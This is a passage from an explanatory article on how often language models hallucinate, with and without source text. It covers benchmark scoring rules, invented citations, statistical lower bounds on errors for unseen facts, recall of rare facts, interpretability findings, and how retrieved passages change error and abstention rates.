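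The denominator also determines how much selecting hard questions changes the rate. A model that answers 500 of 1,000 questions correctly, gets 250 wrong and abstains on 250 is wrong on 25% of all questions. Its AA-Omniscience rate, which leaves correct answers out of the denominator, is 50%. If the test's creators then remove 250 questions that the model answered correctly, it is wrong on 33% of the rest, but its AA-Omniscience rate is still 50%. Removing easy questions therefore cannot explain a high AA-Omniscience rate for a model that had answered them all correctly. But selecting questions that draw wrong answers rather than abstentions, as SimpleQA's rule does, can raise the rate under any of the three denominators.

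### A high rate and a low rate on the same questions

AA-Omniscience v1.1, the edition of October 2026, has 3,000 questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Each model answers them once, without tools. Claude Fable 5.1, at its maximum effort setting, had the highest accuracy, 68.4%, but a hallucination rate of 70.0%. Gemini 4 Argon had an accuracy of 48.3% and the lowest hallucination rate, 4.3%. Multiplying each rate by the share of questions the model did not get right gives the share of all questions on which it was wrong:

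$$\text{Fable 5.1: } (1-0.684)\times 0.700 \approx 0.22$$

$$\text{Gemini 4 Argon: } (1-0.483)\times 0.043 \approx 0.02$$

Fable was wrong on about 22% of all questions and Argon on about 2%, and neither had a source to read. Argon recalled fewer answers than Fable, but when it could not recall one, it seldom gave a false answer. A high closed-book rate is therefore not inevitable, even on specialist questions chosen for their difficulty.

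Because of this caution, Argon abstained or gave only a partial answer on about half of the questions, compared with roughly 10% for Fable. But a model can make few mistakes without holding back this often. Gemini 4 Carbon, which leads the leaderboard, has a net score of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11%. The net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so these figures imply that Carbon got about 59% of the questions right and about 5% wrong. It gave far more correct answers than Argon and only slightly more wrong ones.

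A model with a 70% hallucination rate can also make as many mistakes as one with a much lower rate. When Jackson and colleagues launched the original test in 2025, Claude 4.5 Haiku had an accuracy of 16% and a hallucination rate of 26%, so it was wrong on about 22% of all questions, about the same share as Fable. The editions differ, so this does not establish that the two models are equally reliable, but it does show that readers can learn little from the published rate without the accuracy.

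A model can have a low hallucination rate without knowing much. On an earlier AA-Omniscience leaderboard, MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, had the lowest rate, at 1%. A model that abstained on every question would have a hallucination rate of zero and a net score of zero. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that this net score would have placed it fourth of the 36 models they first tested. A model can also lower its hallucination rate by declining questions it would have answered correctly, because each abstention enlarges the denominator. Artificial Analysis limits this problem in its overall index of model ability by giving accuracy twice the weight of the hallucination rate.

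### When a guess improves the score

A model that is unsure of an answer can guess or abstain, and the scoring rule determines which is better for its score. If only accuracy counts, it should always guess. Wei and colleagues instead combined accuracy with the share of attempted questions that a model got right, in what is called an F-score. With $N$ questions, $c$ correct answers and $i$ incorrect ones, it works out as

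$$F = \frac{2c}{N+c+i}$$

One more guess adds 1 to the denominator, and adds 2 to the numerator if the guess is right. On average, it therefore raises the score whenever its chance of being right is more than half the current F-score. GPT-4o had an F-score of 38.4% on SimpleQA, so any guess with a better than 19% chance would have helped it. Wei and colleagues recognized that the F-score rewards some guessing. They suggested an alternative that gives 1 point for a correct answer, nothing for an abstention and $-p$ points for a wrong answer. Under that rule, a guess is worthwhile only if its chance of being right exceeds

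$$\frac{p}{1+p}$$

AA-Omniscience's net score sets the penalty $p$ at 1, so the threshold is 50%. Fable and Argon then score almost the same, about 46 points each per 100 questions. With a penalty of 9, the threshold rises to 90%, and Argon scores about 28 points while Fable scores about −131. Neither penalty is right for every use. Someone who can check an answer in seconds may prefer Fable, but someone who has to act on it unchecked would be better served by Argon.

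The main measure in SimpleQA Verified is the F-score, which penalizes guessing only lightly. When the benchmark came out in September 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best result, at 55.6%. Google reported 72.1% for Gemini 3 Pro that November. The preview version of that model had the 88% hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience described above. It knew an unusually large number of facts but still guessed at most of the rest.

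Models have some information that could help them decide when to abstain. Wei and colleagues asked models to state their confidence in each answer and found that higher confidence went with higher accuracy, although all the models overstated their confidence. They also asked a model the same question 100 times. Answers that came up more often were more likely to be right, and for o1-preview, an answer's frequency roughly matched its chance of being correct. An answer that changes between attempts is therefore more likely to be wrong, but a user who asks only once can't see whether it changes.

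### Invented references

Asking a model for references is also a closed-book test if the model cannot search. The judge looks up each reference instead of comparing it with a stored answer, and the rate is normally the share of the model's references that are hallucinated. If the model declines to give any references, that response does not affect the rate.

In *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT*, Walters and Wilder (2023) had the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 versions of ChatGPT each write short literature reviews on the same 42 topics. They checked all 636 citations and found that 55% of GPT-3.5's and 18% of GPT-4's were to works that did not exist. Of the citations to real works, 43% of GPT-3.5's and 24% of GPT-4's had substantive errors.

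For *Hallucination Rates and Reference Accuracy of ChatGPT and Bard for Systematic Reviews* (2024), Chelli and colleagues asked chatbots to find the studies that belonged in 11 published medical reviews. They counted a reference as hallucinated if at least two of its title, first author and year were wrong. The rates were 39.6% for GPT-3.5, 28.6% for GPT-4 and 91% for Google's Bard. GPT-4's rate was higher than in the earlier study, but the tasks and definitions differed, since Chelli and colleagues could count a badly garbled reference to a real paper as a hallucination.

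These models are now obsolete, but the problem persists. In 2026, Fan and colleagues tested newer models on research questions drawn from the abstracts of scientific papers. Half the questions came from papers with more than 1,000 citations and half from papers with 5 to 30. The models had to cite their sources and answer two follow-up questions. An automated judge then checked up to five claims from each reply, for a maximum of 1,500 per model.

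Without web search, the reference failed the check for 28.1% of the claims by GPT-5.2 with reasoning and 38.6% of those by Claude Opus 4.5. The overall hallucination rates were 75.3% and 84.0%. The difference, just under half of all claims for each model, comes from misgrounded claims, which cite real works that do not support them. Checking only that the cited papers exist would miss these errors.

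On a sample of about 120 claims, the judge agreed with human annotators 97% of the time about whether a reference was real and 88% of the time about whether it supported the claim. Even so, the reported rates can't be used to tell whether models have become better or worse since 2023, because Fan and colleagues counted claims rather than references and deliberately asked about little-known work in half of their questions. Counting claims meant that a single invented paper could count several times. Across models and subjects, between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a first reply appeared again later in the conversation.

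Long answers can also have lower rates. On LongFact, a test of long answers about well-documented topics, GPT-5 models had rates of around 1% without search.

### Obscure facts and invented ones

In a separate experiment with 350 short questions, Fan and colleagues tested whether models will make up an answer to anything, as an invented reference might suggest. For art and research, they wrote 50 questions per field about real but obscure items and 50 about made-up ones. The real artworks were by lesser-known artists and hung in local galleries, and the real papers had fewer than 50 citations. The questions followed the same templates, so that only the type of item changed. The other 150 questions covered extremely obscure or made-up facts in geography, history and science, without this paired comparison.

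In both art and research, the models abstained more often when the item was made up than when it was real but obscure. With the obscure items, they tended to give wrong answers instead. This is striking because a model can answer a question about a real artwork correctly, whereas any attempt to answer one about a made-up artwork is a hallucination.

Fan and colleagues suggest that a made-up item leaves no consistent trace in the training data, while an obscure real one often leaves some. That trace may be enough for the model to treat the item as real but not to recall its details, and a guess then has some chance of being right. They note that HalluLens similarly found that models could often recognize that an entity did not exist. Their experiment did not examine the training data, so this explanation is still a hypothesis.

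Fan and colleagues found that guessing was most common on real facts that models often fail to recall. If that is right, tests made only of invented items will make models look more cautious than they are on obscure facts. SimpleQA and AA-Omniscience contain questions about real facts of this kind.

GPT-5.2 abstained considerably more with reasoning than without it, especially on the obscure items, while DeepSeek's models tended to abstain less with it. All the models abstained much more on these short questions than in the long, cited answers of the main benchmark. A model can simply reply that it doesn't know the answer to a short question, but in a long answer it would have to decide separately about each of dozens of claims.

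## Why recalling a fact fails more often than restating one

A model summarizing an article can copy a date from it. Without the article, the model has to produce the date from its weights, which is impossible if the date was never in its training data and nothing else implies it. Kalai and Vempala built a statistical argument on this problem in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023).

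The argument covers arbitrary facts, which follow from no rule, such as a person's birthday. It does not cover systematic facts, such as 572 being less than 120,523, because a model that has learned the rule can compare numbers that were not in its training data.

### A minimum error rate for facts with no pattern

The argument is about base models, which have been pretrained to predict text but have not had the later training that turns them into chatbots. Kalai and Vempala give the example of a sentence saying that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at Salumeria for lunch last Tuesday. People write sentences like this, so a good predictor should give them some probability. But if the model generates text according to those probabilities, most of the lunches it describes will never have happened.

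How often this happens depends on how many facts are missing from the training data. Statisticians can estimate that with the Good–Turing method, which uses the share of a sample made up of items that occur exactly once as a rough estimate of the chance that the next item will be new. Suppose a model trains on 100 statements about birthdays. Eighty give Einstein's, and the other 20 each give the birthday of a different person. Those 20 are 20% of the sample, so about a fifth of further statements from the same source should be about someone new.

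A calibrated model gives each statement a probability that matches, on average, how often such statements occur in the kind of text it trained on. It therefore has to put about a fifth of its probability on statements about people whose birthdays were not in the training data. The model has no basis for picking the right date for any of these people, so nearly all of these statements will be false.

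The proof assumes that each document contains at most one fact, that the training data contain no errors, and that false statements vastly outnumber true ones. It also assumes that, given the training data, all unseen statements are equally likely to be true and have the same expected frequency. Documents are independent samples from a source that never changes, and the model writes without a prompt. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

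$$H \geq M - C - \frac{3e^{-s}}{\delta} - \sqrt{\frac{6\ln(6/\delta)}{n}}$$

Here $H$ is the share of the model's statements that are false, and $M$ is the number of facts seen exactly once divided by the number of training documents, $n$. $C$ measures miscalibration, and $s$ measures how rare true statements are, with at most $e^{-s}$ true statements for every false one. The last two terms are very small when false statements far outnumber true ones and the training set is large, which leaves $M - C$.

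In 2025, Kalai, Vempala and two colleagues extended the result to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know". In this version, published by OpenAI, each question has one correct answer, picked at random from the possible ones. With at least 99% probability,

$$\text{error rate} \geq r - \frac{2}{E} - \frac{35+6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - C$$

where $r$ is the number of questions that the training data answer exactly once, divided by the number of training examples, $N$. $E$ is the smallest number of wrong answers available for any question, and $C$ is a slightly different measure of miscalibration.

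For example, suppose a perfectly calibrated model trains on 100 million examples about birthdays, and 20 million people's birthdays appear exactly once. There are 364 wrong dates for each person, so

$$\text{error rate} \geq 0.20 - 0.0055 - 0.0146 \approx 0.18$$

The paper also proves that a calibrated model can keep its error rate to about 20.1% in this case, which is close to the minimum.

The unavoidable errors are about people whose birthdays the model never saw. It may well memorize the birthdays it saw once, but their number matters because it indicates how many others are missing. The 18% is an average over questions asked as often as they appear in the training text, where Einstein appears often. A test made up only of people missing from the training data would have a much higher error rate, unless the model abstained.

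### What the bound leaves out

A finished chatbot can avoid hallucinating despite the bound. OpenAI's paper describes a trivial system that never hallucinates. It looks up answers in a fixed database, does arithmetic with a calculator, and otherwise says "I don't know". This system isn't calibrated in the sense the bound requires, because it abstains far more often than its training text does. Later training can also make a real model abstain more often, and Gemini 4 Argon's low hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience shows that abstaining can work on hard questions.

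Pretraining pushes models towards calibration. It rewards a model for giving high probability to the text that comes next. If the model gave its most confident statements too much probability overall, lowering those probabilities would improve its score, so training tends to correct this overconfidence. GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining, but less so after reinforcement learning.

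Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show that, under similar assumptions about unseen facts, any model that produces statements absent from its training data will probably hallucinate, whether or not it is calibrated. More training data does not solve this as long as the model keeps producing new statements. To avoid errors on missing facts, the model has to abstain from making claims about them.

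The assumption that unseen statements are all equally likely to be true holds for birthdays but for little of science. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, point out that discovery would be practically impossible if it held there. They trained models to propose chemical formulas and DNA changes, and scored them on results published after the models' knowledge cutoffs. Models whose training sets had more facts that appeared only once made more discoveries. Where facts follow patterns, as in these fields, a model's guesses about unseen facts can be much better than random.

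The bound is also hard to apply numerically to a real model. In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) tested how hallucination, rare facts and calibration are related, and found that the size of each term's effect varied a lot with the model's type and capacity and with the data. They treated the bound as a qualitative guide to the relationship.

Kalai and Vempala's argument explains only some closed-book errors. They say that it does not explain invented references, because a real paper usually appears in many places, including its authors' websites and publication indexes. It probably does not explain errors on most SimpleQA questions either, since their answers are on Wikipedia. Models get these questions wrong for other reasons, such as limited capacity or failure to recall what they have stored.

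### Why a summary has no such minimum

OpenAI's paper derives the bound from a more general result about telling valid statements from errors. Take a set of statements, half valid and half random errors, and use a language model to sort them by labelling a statement valid if the model gives it more than a certain probability. For a calibrated model with many more possible errors than valid responses,

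$$\text{error rate when writing} \gtrsim 2 \times \text{error rate when sorting}$$

For birthdays missing from the training data, the sorting is wrong about half the time, so almost everything the model writes about them will be wrong.

When a model summarizes an article, the article is part of the prompt, so the model can check whether the article supports a statement even if the fact appeared nowhere in its training data. A model that reads well enough could sort supported from unsupported statements almost perfectly, and the formula would then give a minimum error rate near zero. Kalai and Vempala similarly see no clear statistical argument that hallucinations that conflict with a source must occur, because one could check each output against the source and discard those with mistakes.

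Grounded errors are therefore avoidable in principle, though they may still be common in practice. A model can improve a summary by reading the source more accurately, but in closed-book recall, better reading can't help it work out a stranger's birthday from a prompt that doesn't contain the date.

### Why later training does not stop the guessing

Developers could reduce errors on missing facts by training models to abstain more often. OpenAI's paper argues that they have had little incentive to, because most influential tests score only accuracy and therefore reward guessing. Of ten popular benchmarks examined in the paper, nine gave no credit for abstaining, and the tenth gave partial credit at most.

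"Why Language Models Hallucinate" illustrates failed recall with the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, its first author. Asked to give the date only if it knew, DeepSeek-V3 gave a different wrong date on each of three attempts. The authors propose that tests state the penalty for a wrong answer in each question's instructions, to make clear how confident a model should be before answering.

Results on rare facts are consistent with this. *FlagEval Findings Report* (2025) tested models on questions such as how many goals Sun Jihai scored in the Premier League. GPT-5 at minimal reasoning got 74.4% right and 24.4% wrong, and abstained on 1.3%. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 81.4% right and never abstained. When these models failed, they nearly always gave a wrong answer rather than abstaining. These results do not show that benchmarks caused this behavior, and OpenAI's paper reports no experiment that trains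 otherwise identical models under different scoring rules.

Summaries lack this incentive, because a model can leave out a detail it is unsure about without hurting its faithfulness score.

### What happens as facts become rarer

*Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022) tested whether models recall rare facts less well by counting the training documents relevant to each question. For "In what city was the poet Dante born?", a relevant document was one that mentioned both Dante and Florence. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered 25% of trivia questions correctly when there were about 10 relevant documents, and more than 55% when there were about 10,000. The counts are rough. When the researchers read one of these documents for each of 300 questions, only a third contained enough information to answer the question.

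People who had the relevant Wikipedia text did best on questions about rare facts, which suggests that these questions are not simply harder. The researchers also trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model twice, the second time without the documents relevant to a sample of questions, which made up about 30% of the data. Accuracy fell substantially on questions that had originally had many relevant documents, while both versions did badly on questions that had few. This is good evidence that the relevant documents caused the higher accuracy.

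Kandpal and colleagues then gave GPT-Neo models the Wikipedia passage containing each answer. Accuracy rose sharply, especially for rare facts, and the models did better on rare facts than on common ones. The researchers suggest that questions about rare facts are often simpler once the right text is available. The experiment isolates the difference between recalling and restating unusually well because the models and questions stayed the same.

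In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022) used Wikipedia page views to measure how popular a question's subject was. They built PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions on 16 kinds of fact, such as who directed a film. GPT-3 answered 35% of all the questions correctly, but only 19% of the 4,000 about the least popular subjects. On those 4,000, the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX scored 16% and a related 6-billion-parameter model scored 15%, so the larger size barely helped. Popularity mattered less for questions such as which country something is in, probably because models could guess the answer from a name.

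Kandpal and colleagues found that larger models were better at recalling rare facts, but that the improvement was slow. Extrapolating this trend from the models of 2022, they estimated that BLOOM would need more than $10^{18}$ parameters to match a strong system trained for question answering. Newer models have far better recall.

### Stored but not recalled

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested whether current models get facts wrong because they never stored them or because they cannot retrieve them. They tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia in two ways. To see whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the original article up to the point where the answer appeared, then asked it to continue the text or answer a question. To see whether it could recall the fact, they asked four questions without the article. Two asked for the original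 answer, and two reversed the relationship. For example, a model might be asked where Oasis played their first gig, and then which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts by this measure, but without extended reasoning they failed to recall 25–33%. The leading models stored popular and rare facts at rates only a few percentage points apart, but their recall rates for the two often differed by more than 25 points. With reasoning turned on, models recovered 40–65% of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly.

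The two measures aren't equally strict, which makes the gap look larger. A fact counted as stored if the model passed either of two tasks, but as recalled only if it passed all four questions. Passing meant getting more than half of the gradable attempts right. But strictness alone doesn't easily explain the large difference between popular and rare facts, because the same rules applied to both. The facts also all come from Wikipedia, so they don't represent everything people ask about.

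This result changes how the older studies should be read, because the rarity of a Wikipedia fact now seems to affect mainly whether leading models can recall it, rather than whether they learned it. The result also suggests that a text can help even when it does not contain the answer. The test for storage supplied about 100 words of the original article without the answer, and models often then produced a fact that they had not produced in response to a plain question.

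Rare facts are still difficult for language models, though how difficult varies between models. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) tested whether models could give complete answers to 1,094 questions about rare facts. Kimi K3 did so for 52.4%, Gemini 3.1 Pro for 50.4% and GPT-5.5 for 50.2%. Open models with fewer than 10 billion parameters averaged 5.5%. These figures are not hallucination rates, because an incomplete answer isn't necessarily false.

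In an exception to the usual pattern, *Beyond Questions* (2026) found that a model can recall more about well-known subjects without making a smaller share of errors. The paper grouped 600 subjects by popularity, measured by how many statements Wikidata (a public database of facts) had about each. From the least to the most popular group, GPT-5.4's recall (the share of known facts it produced) rose from 34% to 47%, but its precision (the share of its claims that were correct) fell from 69% to 62%. DeepSeek V3.2 improved on both measures, with its precision rising from 37% to 48%.

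Recall may fail partly because different things share a name. Braslavski, Iarosh and colleagues (2026), in *The Chronicles of RiDiC*, built a test of 3,000 rivers, natural disasters and car models, and noticed that less popular items were more likely to share a name with something else. English Wikipedia lists eight rivers named Colorado River. If a question does not specify which one, a model may recall a true fact about the wrong river. A supplied article would normally prevent this mistake.

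### What researchers have found inside models

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, studied Google's Gemma 2 models with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters using sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into separate patterns called features. Some features were active for films, athletes and other subjects the model could recall facts about, and others for subjects it did not recognize. Artificially strengthening the "unknown" features made the chat model refuse questions about familiar subjects, while strengthening the "known" ones made it invent details about unfamiliar subjects. The researchers had found these features in the base model, so later training probably reused an existing signal to control refusals.

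Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) describes a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Features that lead the model to decline to answer are active by default, and features for familiar subjects suppress them. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous paper that he did not write. According to Anthropic, his name was familiar enough to suppress the refusal, even though the model could not recall one of his papers. This fits Fan and colleagues' finding that models guess more about obscure real things than about made-up ones.

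Restating a fact relies partly on different components from recalling one. Attention heads are parts of a model that carry information from one place in the text to another. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues described heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy what came after it (*In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, 2022). If an article has "Zac Goldsmith" in its first line, such a head makes "Goldsmith" more likely the next time the model writes "Zac". Wu, Wang and colleagues found a small set of heads that copy relevant details from long documents (*Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, 2024). When they disabled these heads, models could no longer find the details and hallucinated instead. Answers that came directly from stored knowledge were less affected.

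A model's internal activity can also contain a correct answer that the model does not give. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) reviews several studies in which researchers could read the correct answer from this activity even though the model's output was wrong. In one study, models ranked the correct answer above the incorrect ones but never wrote it, even after many attempts.

These findings come from particular models, many of them small, and from simple prompts. The evidence about copying heads is strongest for small models, and the work on known subjects covers two Gemma models and one Claude model in the most detail. We can reasonably expect similar mechanisms in the leading models of 2026, but these studies did not test those models.

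### How a model goes wrong with the source in front of it

Having the right text in the prompt does not guarantee that a model will use it correctly. OpenAI's paper reports that DeepSeek-V3, asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, although the word was in the question. The paper attributes this partly to models processing text in chunks rather than letters. DeepSeek-R1, which can spell the word out before answering, counts letters reliably.

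Longer sources create more chances to combine the wrong details, as in the 2020 summary that called Sadiq Khan a former mayor of London. Copying words accurately does not prevent this mistake, because the parts are copied correctly and only the connection between them is wrong.

A model can also use its stored knowledge in place of the source. Mallen and colleagues cite earlier studies in which models ignored retrieved passages and relied on parametric knowledge. This is most visible when a passage contradicts what the model has stored, but the model can also add a detail that the source omits. The added detail may be true, as with the election year in the London summary.

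In other cases, the model presents its own conclusion as something the document states, as ChatGPT did when it described a TikTok ban as retaliation. Pretraining may encourage such errors, because a likely explanation is also a likely continuation of the text.

Checking outputs against the source, as Kalai and Vempala suggest, could in principle catch all of these errors, but current checkers are not reliable enough. Even with human annotations to work from, FaithJudge missed about a fifth of the bad summaries in the deliberately hard FaithBench set.

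## What changes when retrieved passages are supplied

Summarization tests and retrieval-augmented generation both put source text in the prompt. In a summarization test, the task is to summarize the supplied article, so it can't be the wrong article. With retrieval, software chooses the passages, and they may omit the answer or get it wrong.

### From a question to a cited answer

Wu, Wu and Zou (2024), in *ClashEval*, asked OpenAI's GPT-4o which city Ivan Rybovalov was born in on 29 November 1981. Without a retrieved passage, GPT-4o answered Kharkiv, but the correct answer is Simferopol. A product with retrieval would answer the same question in several steps, each of which could go wrong.

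The product first turns the question into a search query, and a query that spells the surname differently could miss every useful page. It then searches the web or a private collection and might return a page about another Rybovalov. Next it ranks the results and keeps the best few, so it may discard the right page. Finally it puts the remaining text in the prompt, often after shortening it, and may cut the sentence that gives the birthplace. In *Sufficient Context*, for example, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) kept five passages per question for one dataset and cut off all contexts at 6,000 tokens.

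A single search may also stop too early. Google Research's *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform’s Agentic RAG*, which describes a Google product, gives the example of a question asking for the specifications of the server used in "Project X". The search finds a document with the server's ID, but the specifications are in another database, and the system does not go on to search there. Google's remedy is a system that keeps searching until it has enough information to answer.

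Faithfulness and factuality checks score only the claims a model writes, so whether they count one of these mistakes depends on the model's answer. If the answer is "I don't know," neither check counts an error. If the model repeats the other Rybovalov's birthplace, and nothing on the page shows that he is the wrong man, only the factuality check counts an error. If it guesses Kharkiv without support, both checks do. If it correctly recalls Simferopol from training, only the faithfulness check does.

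The model can also misread a good passage, for example by giving the city where Rybovalov went to school as his birthplace. Both checks would catch this error. Finally, the model may correctly answer Simferopol but cite a page that gives only his date of birth. Both checks can pass this answer if another passage in the prompt supports it, so catching the mistake requires checking the citation separately.

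Some systems search only when it seems necessary. *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations through Domain-Grounded Tiered Retrieval* (Haque, Mehdi and colleagues, 2026) describes one built around Llama 3.1 8B. The system first answers closed-book and scores how reliable its claims are. If the score is high enough, it returns that answer without searching. Otherwise it searches trusted sources on the subject, then the open web if necessary. It discards irrelevant documents, writes a new answer and checks each claim against the remaining documents. If it still can't find support, it returns an apology instead of an answer.

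This system would output a mistake the model was confident about before any search took place, and only a factuality check could count it, because there would be no passage to compare it with. The final claim check compares the answer with the retrieved documents, so it cannot catch an error that the model copied from them.

### Four kinds of passage

The table shows how the two checks score answers to the Rybovalov question when the passage is sufficient, insufficient, wrong, or in conflict with what the model has stored. GPT-4o gave the answers in the first and third rows, and the other two are hypothetical.

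| Case | City in the passage | Answer | Faithfulness check | Factuality check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient and correct | Simferopol | Simferopol | Pass | Pass |
| Insufficient | None | Kharkiv | Fail | Fail |
| Wrong | Sevastopol | Sevastopol | Pass | Fail |
| Conflict, and the model keeps its stored answer | Simferopol | Kharkiv | Fail | Fail |

Conflict overlaps with the other cases because it depends on both the passage and what the model has stored. GPT-4o's unaided answer was Kharkiv, so the correct passage conflicted with it, and following the passage fixed the mistake. If GPT-4o had stored Simferopol, following the wrong passage would have introduced a mistake. The answer passes a faithfulness check in both cases because it follows the passage.

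When facts change, a retrieved passage is likely to conflict with a model's training data in a useful way. *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025) gives the example of how many food allergens must be labeled in the United States. The number has been nine since sesame was added in 2023, so a model with older training data may need the passage to correct it.

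Wu and colleagues also tried an absurd version of the Rybovalov passage that gave his birthplace as "Simpsonsopolis". GPT-4o answered Simferopol, perhaps because the names are similar, though it had given a different answer without the passage. Simferopol would pass a factuality check but fail a faithfulness check because it isn't the city in the passage.

### When the passages do not contain the answer

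Joren and colleagues define a context as sufficient if some answer to the question is plausible given the information in it. That answer doesn't have to be true, so the Sevastopol passage is sufficient even though it is wrong. This lets software apply the label before anyone knows the right answer. Incomplete, inconclusive and contradictory contexts are insufficient. If the question is which country Ali lives in, "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took the train from Paris to Marseille makes the context sufficient.

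The researchers first labelled the contexts in 115 question-context pairs by hand as sufficient or insufficient, without using the stored answers. Gemini 1.5 Pro, given instructions and one example, agreed with 93% of these labels, while searching the context for the stored answer agreed with 81%. The researchers then used Gemini to label three larger datasets. On Musique, where each question requires combining two to four facts, 55.4% of the contexts were insufficient, although the dataset comes with 20 passages per question. On FreshQA, whose creators picked web pages by hand to support each answer, about 23% were insufficient.

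The next table gives results for the 115 hand-labelled pairs. Joren and colleagues count every wrong answer as a hallucination, whatever the passage contained.

| Model | Wrong, sufficient context | Abstained, sufficient context | Wrong, insufficient context | Abstained, insufficient context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.2% | 11.1% | 36.5% | 53.8% |
| GPT-4o | 12.7% | 4.8% | 15.4% | 61.5% |
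| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 14.3% | 1.6% | 40.4% | 50.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 17.5% | 4.8% | 19.2% | 73.1% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 25.4% | 3.2% | 34.6% | 55.8% |

Every model was wrong more often when the context was insufficient, but the difference ranged from under 2 percentage points for Gemini 1.5 Flash to 33 for Claude. Only 63 questions had sufficient context and 52 did not, so Claude's 3.2% error rate with sufficient context represents two wrong answers. On the larger datasets, some answers given with sufficient context were marked wrong because the passage disagreed with the reference answer, and a check of whether they were faithful to the passage would have passed them.

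The clearest comparison between retrieved passages and no context at all comes from Mistral 7B, a small open model tested on the same Musique questions both ways. Closed-book, it got 6.6% right and 63.6% wrong, and abstained on 29.8%. With retrieved passages, it got 28.8% right and 59.4% wrong, and abstained on 11.8%. Retrieval more than quadrupled the correct answers but barely reduced the wrong ones, because the model abstained much less.

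The AA-Omniscience formula, which divides wrong answers by all questions the model did not get right, would make retrieval look harmful here. Mistral's hallucination rate would rise from 68% to 83%, even though it gave more correct answers and fewer wrong ones with retrieval.

Larger models also abstained less with retrieval. Joren and colleagues report that abstentions fell from 84.1% to 52% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 34.4% to 31.2% for GPT-4o, and from 100% to 18.6% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. They suggest that having any context at all may make a model more confident. Rashtchian and Juan, who also worked on the project, report that Gemma answered 10.2% of questions incorrectly with no context and 66.1% with insufficient context.

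These comparisons probably overstate the effect. Gemma's 10.2% is for a whole dataset, while its 66.1% is only for questions whose retrieved passages were insufficient, and those questions may be harder. Claude's 52% is probably also only for such questions, because with retrieval Claude answered at least half of each dataset correctly, so it could not have abstained on 52% of any of them. Gemini's 100% is for FreshQA, where many answers change over time and a model without documents has good reason to decline. Mistral's results don't have these problems, and its abstention rate on Musique still fell by 18 points. On HotpotQA, another dataset, its rate rose slightly, from 7.6% to 9.2%, so retrieval does not always reduce abstention.

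### Why a system should not always refuse

A product that refused to answer whenever the context was insufficient would lose many correct answers, because leading models in the study still answered 35–62% of such questions correctly. Sometimes they had stored the answer, and on yes-or-no questions they could guess it. In other cases, the context supplied part of what they needed. One question asked who originally voiced the character whose series includes *Mickey's Safari in Letterland*. The context said that this was a video game and, separately, that Walt Disney voiced Mickey Mouse. A model only had to infer that the game was about Mickey.

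Joren and colleagues trained a simple statistical model to predict errors from the language model's confidence and whether the context was sufficient to answer the question. Their system abstained when the predicted risk of error was too high. Among the questions it answered, the share of correct answers rose by 2–10% for Gemini, GPT and Gemma models.

Training the language model to abstain worked less well. The researchers fine-tuned Mistral on examples in which they had replaced a fifth of the answers with "I don't know". On Musique, its abstention rate then fell from 11.8% to 1–2%, and its wrong answers rose to about 75%. Fine-tuning without the "I don't know" answers eliminated abstention altogether, so including them helped only slightly.

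Telling a model to abstain also has limits. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) tested small models on the same questions with supportive, degraded, missing and misleading evidence. For the misleading condition, the paper replaced the answer in one passage with a plausible false one, placed that passage among four that lacked the answer, and counted only abstention as correct. Related work discussed in *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) found that telling models to abstain is effective when evidence is absent, but not when it points to a false answer. In the prompt, a misleading passage looks like a sufficient one, and an answer that repeats it would pass a faithfulness check.

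*When the Knowledge Runs Out* also considers passages that cover only part of a question. The model should then answer that part and abstain on the rest, which a single label per question cannot represent.

### When the passage is wrong

Wu and colleagues measured how often models follow a wrong passage. They wrote 1,294 questions about drug doses, news, sports records, dates, names and places, each with a passage that contained the answer. They then altered the answer in each passage, with changes ranging from slight to absurd, and asked six models each question with and without the passage.

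When their unaided answers were right but the passage was wrong, GPT-4o adopted the false answer 60.8% of the time and Claude 3 Opus 31.3%. The other four models ranged from 40.1% for Claude 3 Sonnet to 62.6% for GPT-3.5. The models were less likely to adopt an error if they had given their unaided answer a high probability. Across the six subjects, they followed the passage roughly 1 to 4.5 percentage points less often for each 10-point rise in that probability.

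Models were also less likely to adopt an error from the passage when it was more extreme. One question asked for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation, for which the reference answer was 30 mg. Without a passage, GPT-4o answered 20 mg. It answered 45 mg when the passage gave that dose, but when the passage gave 300 mg, it answered 20 mg again.

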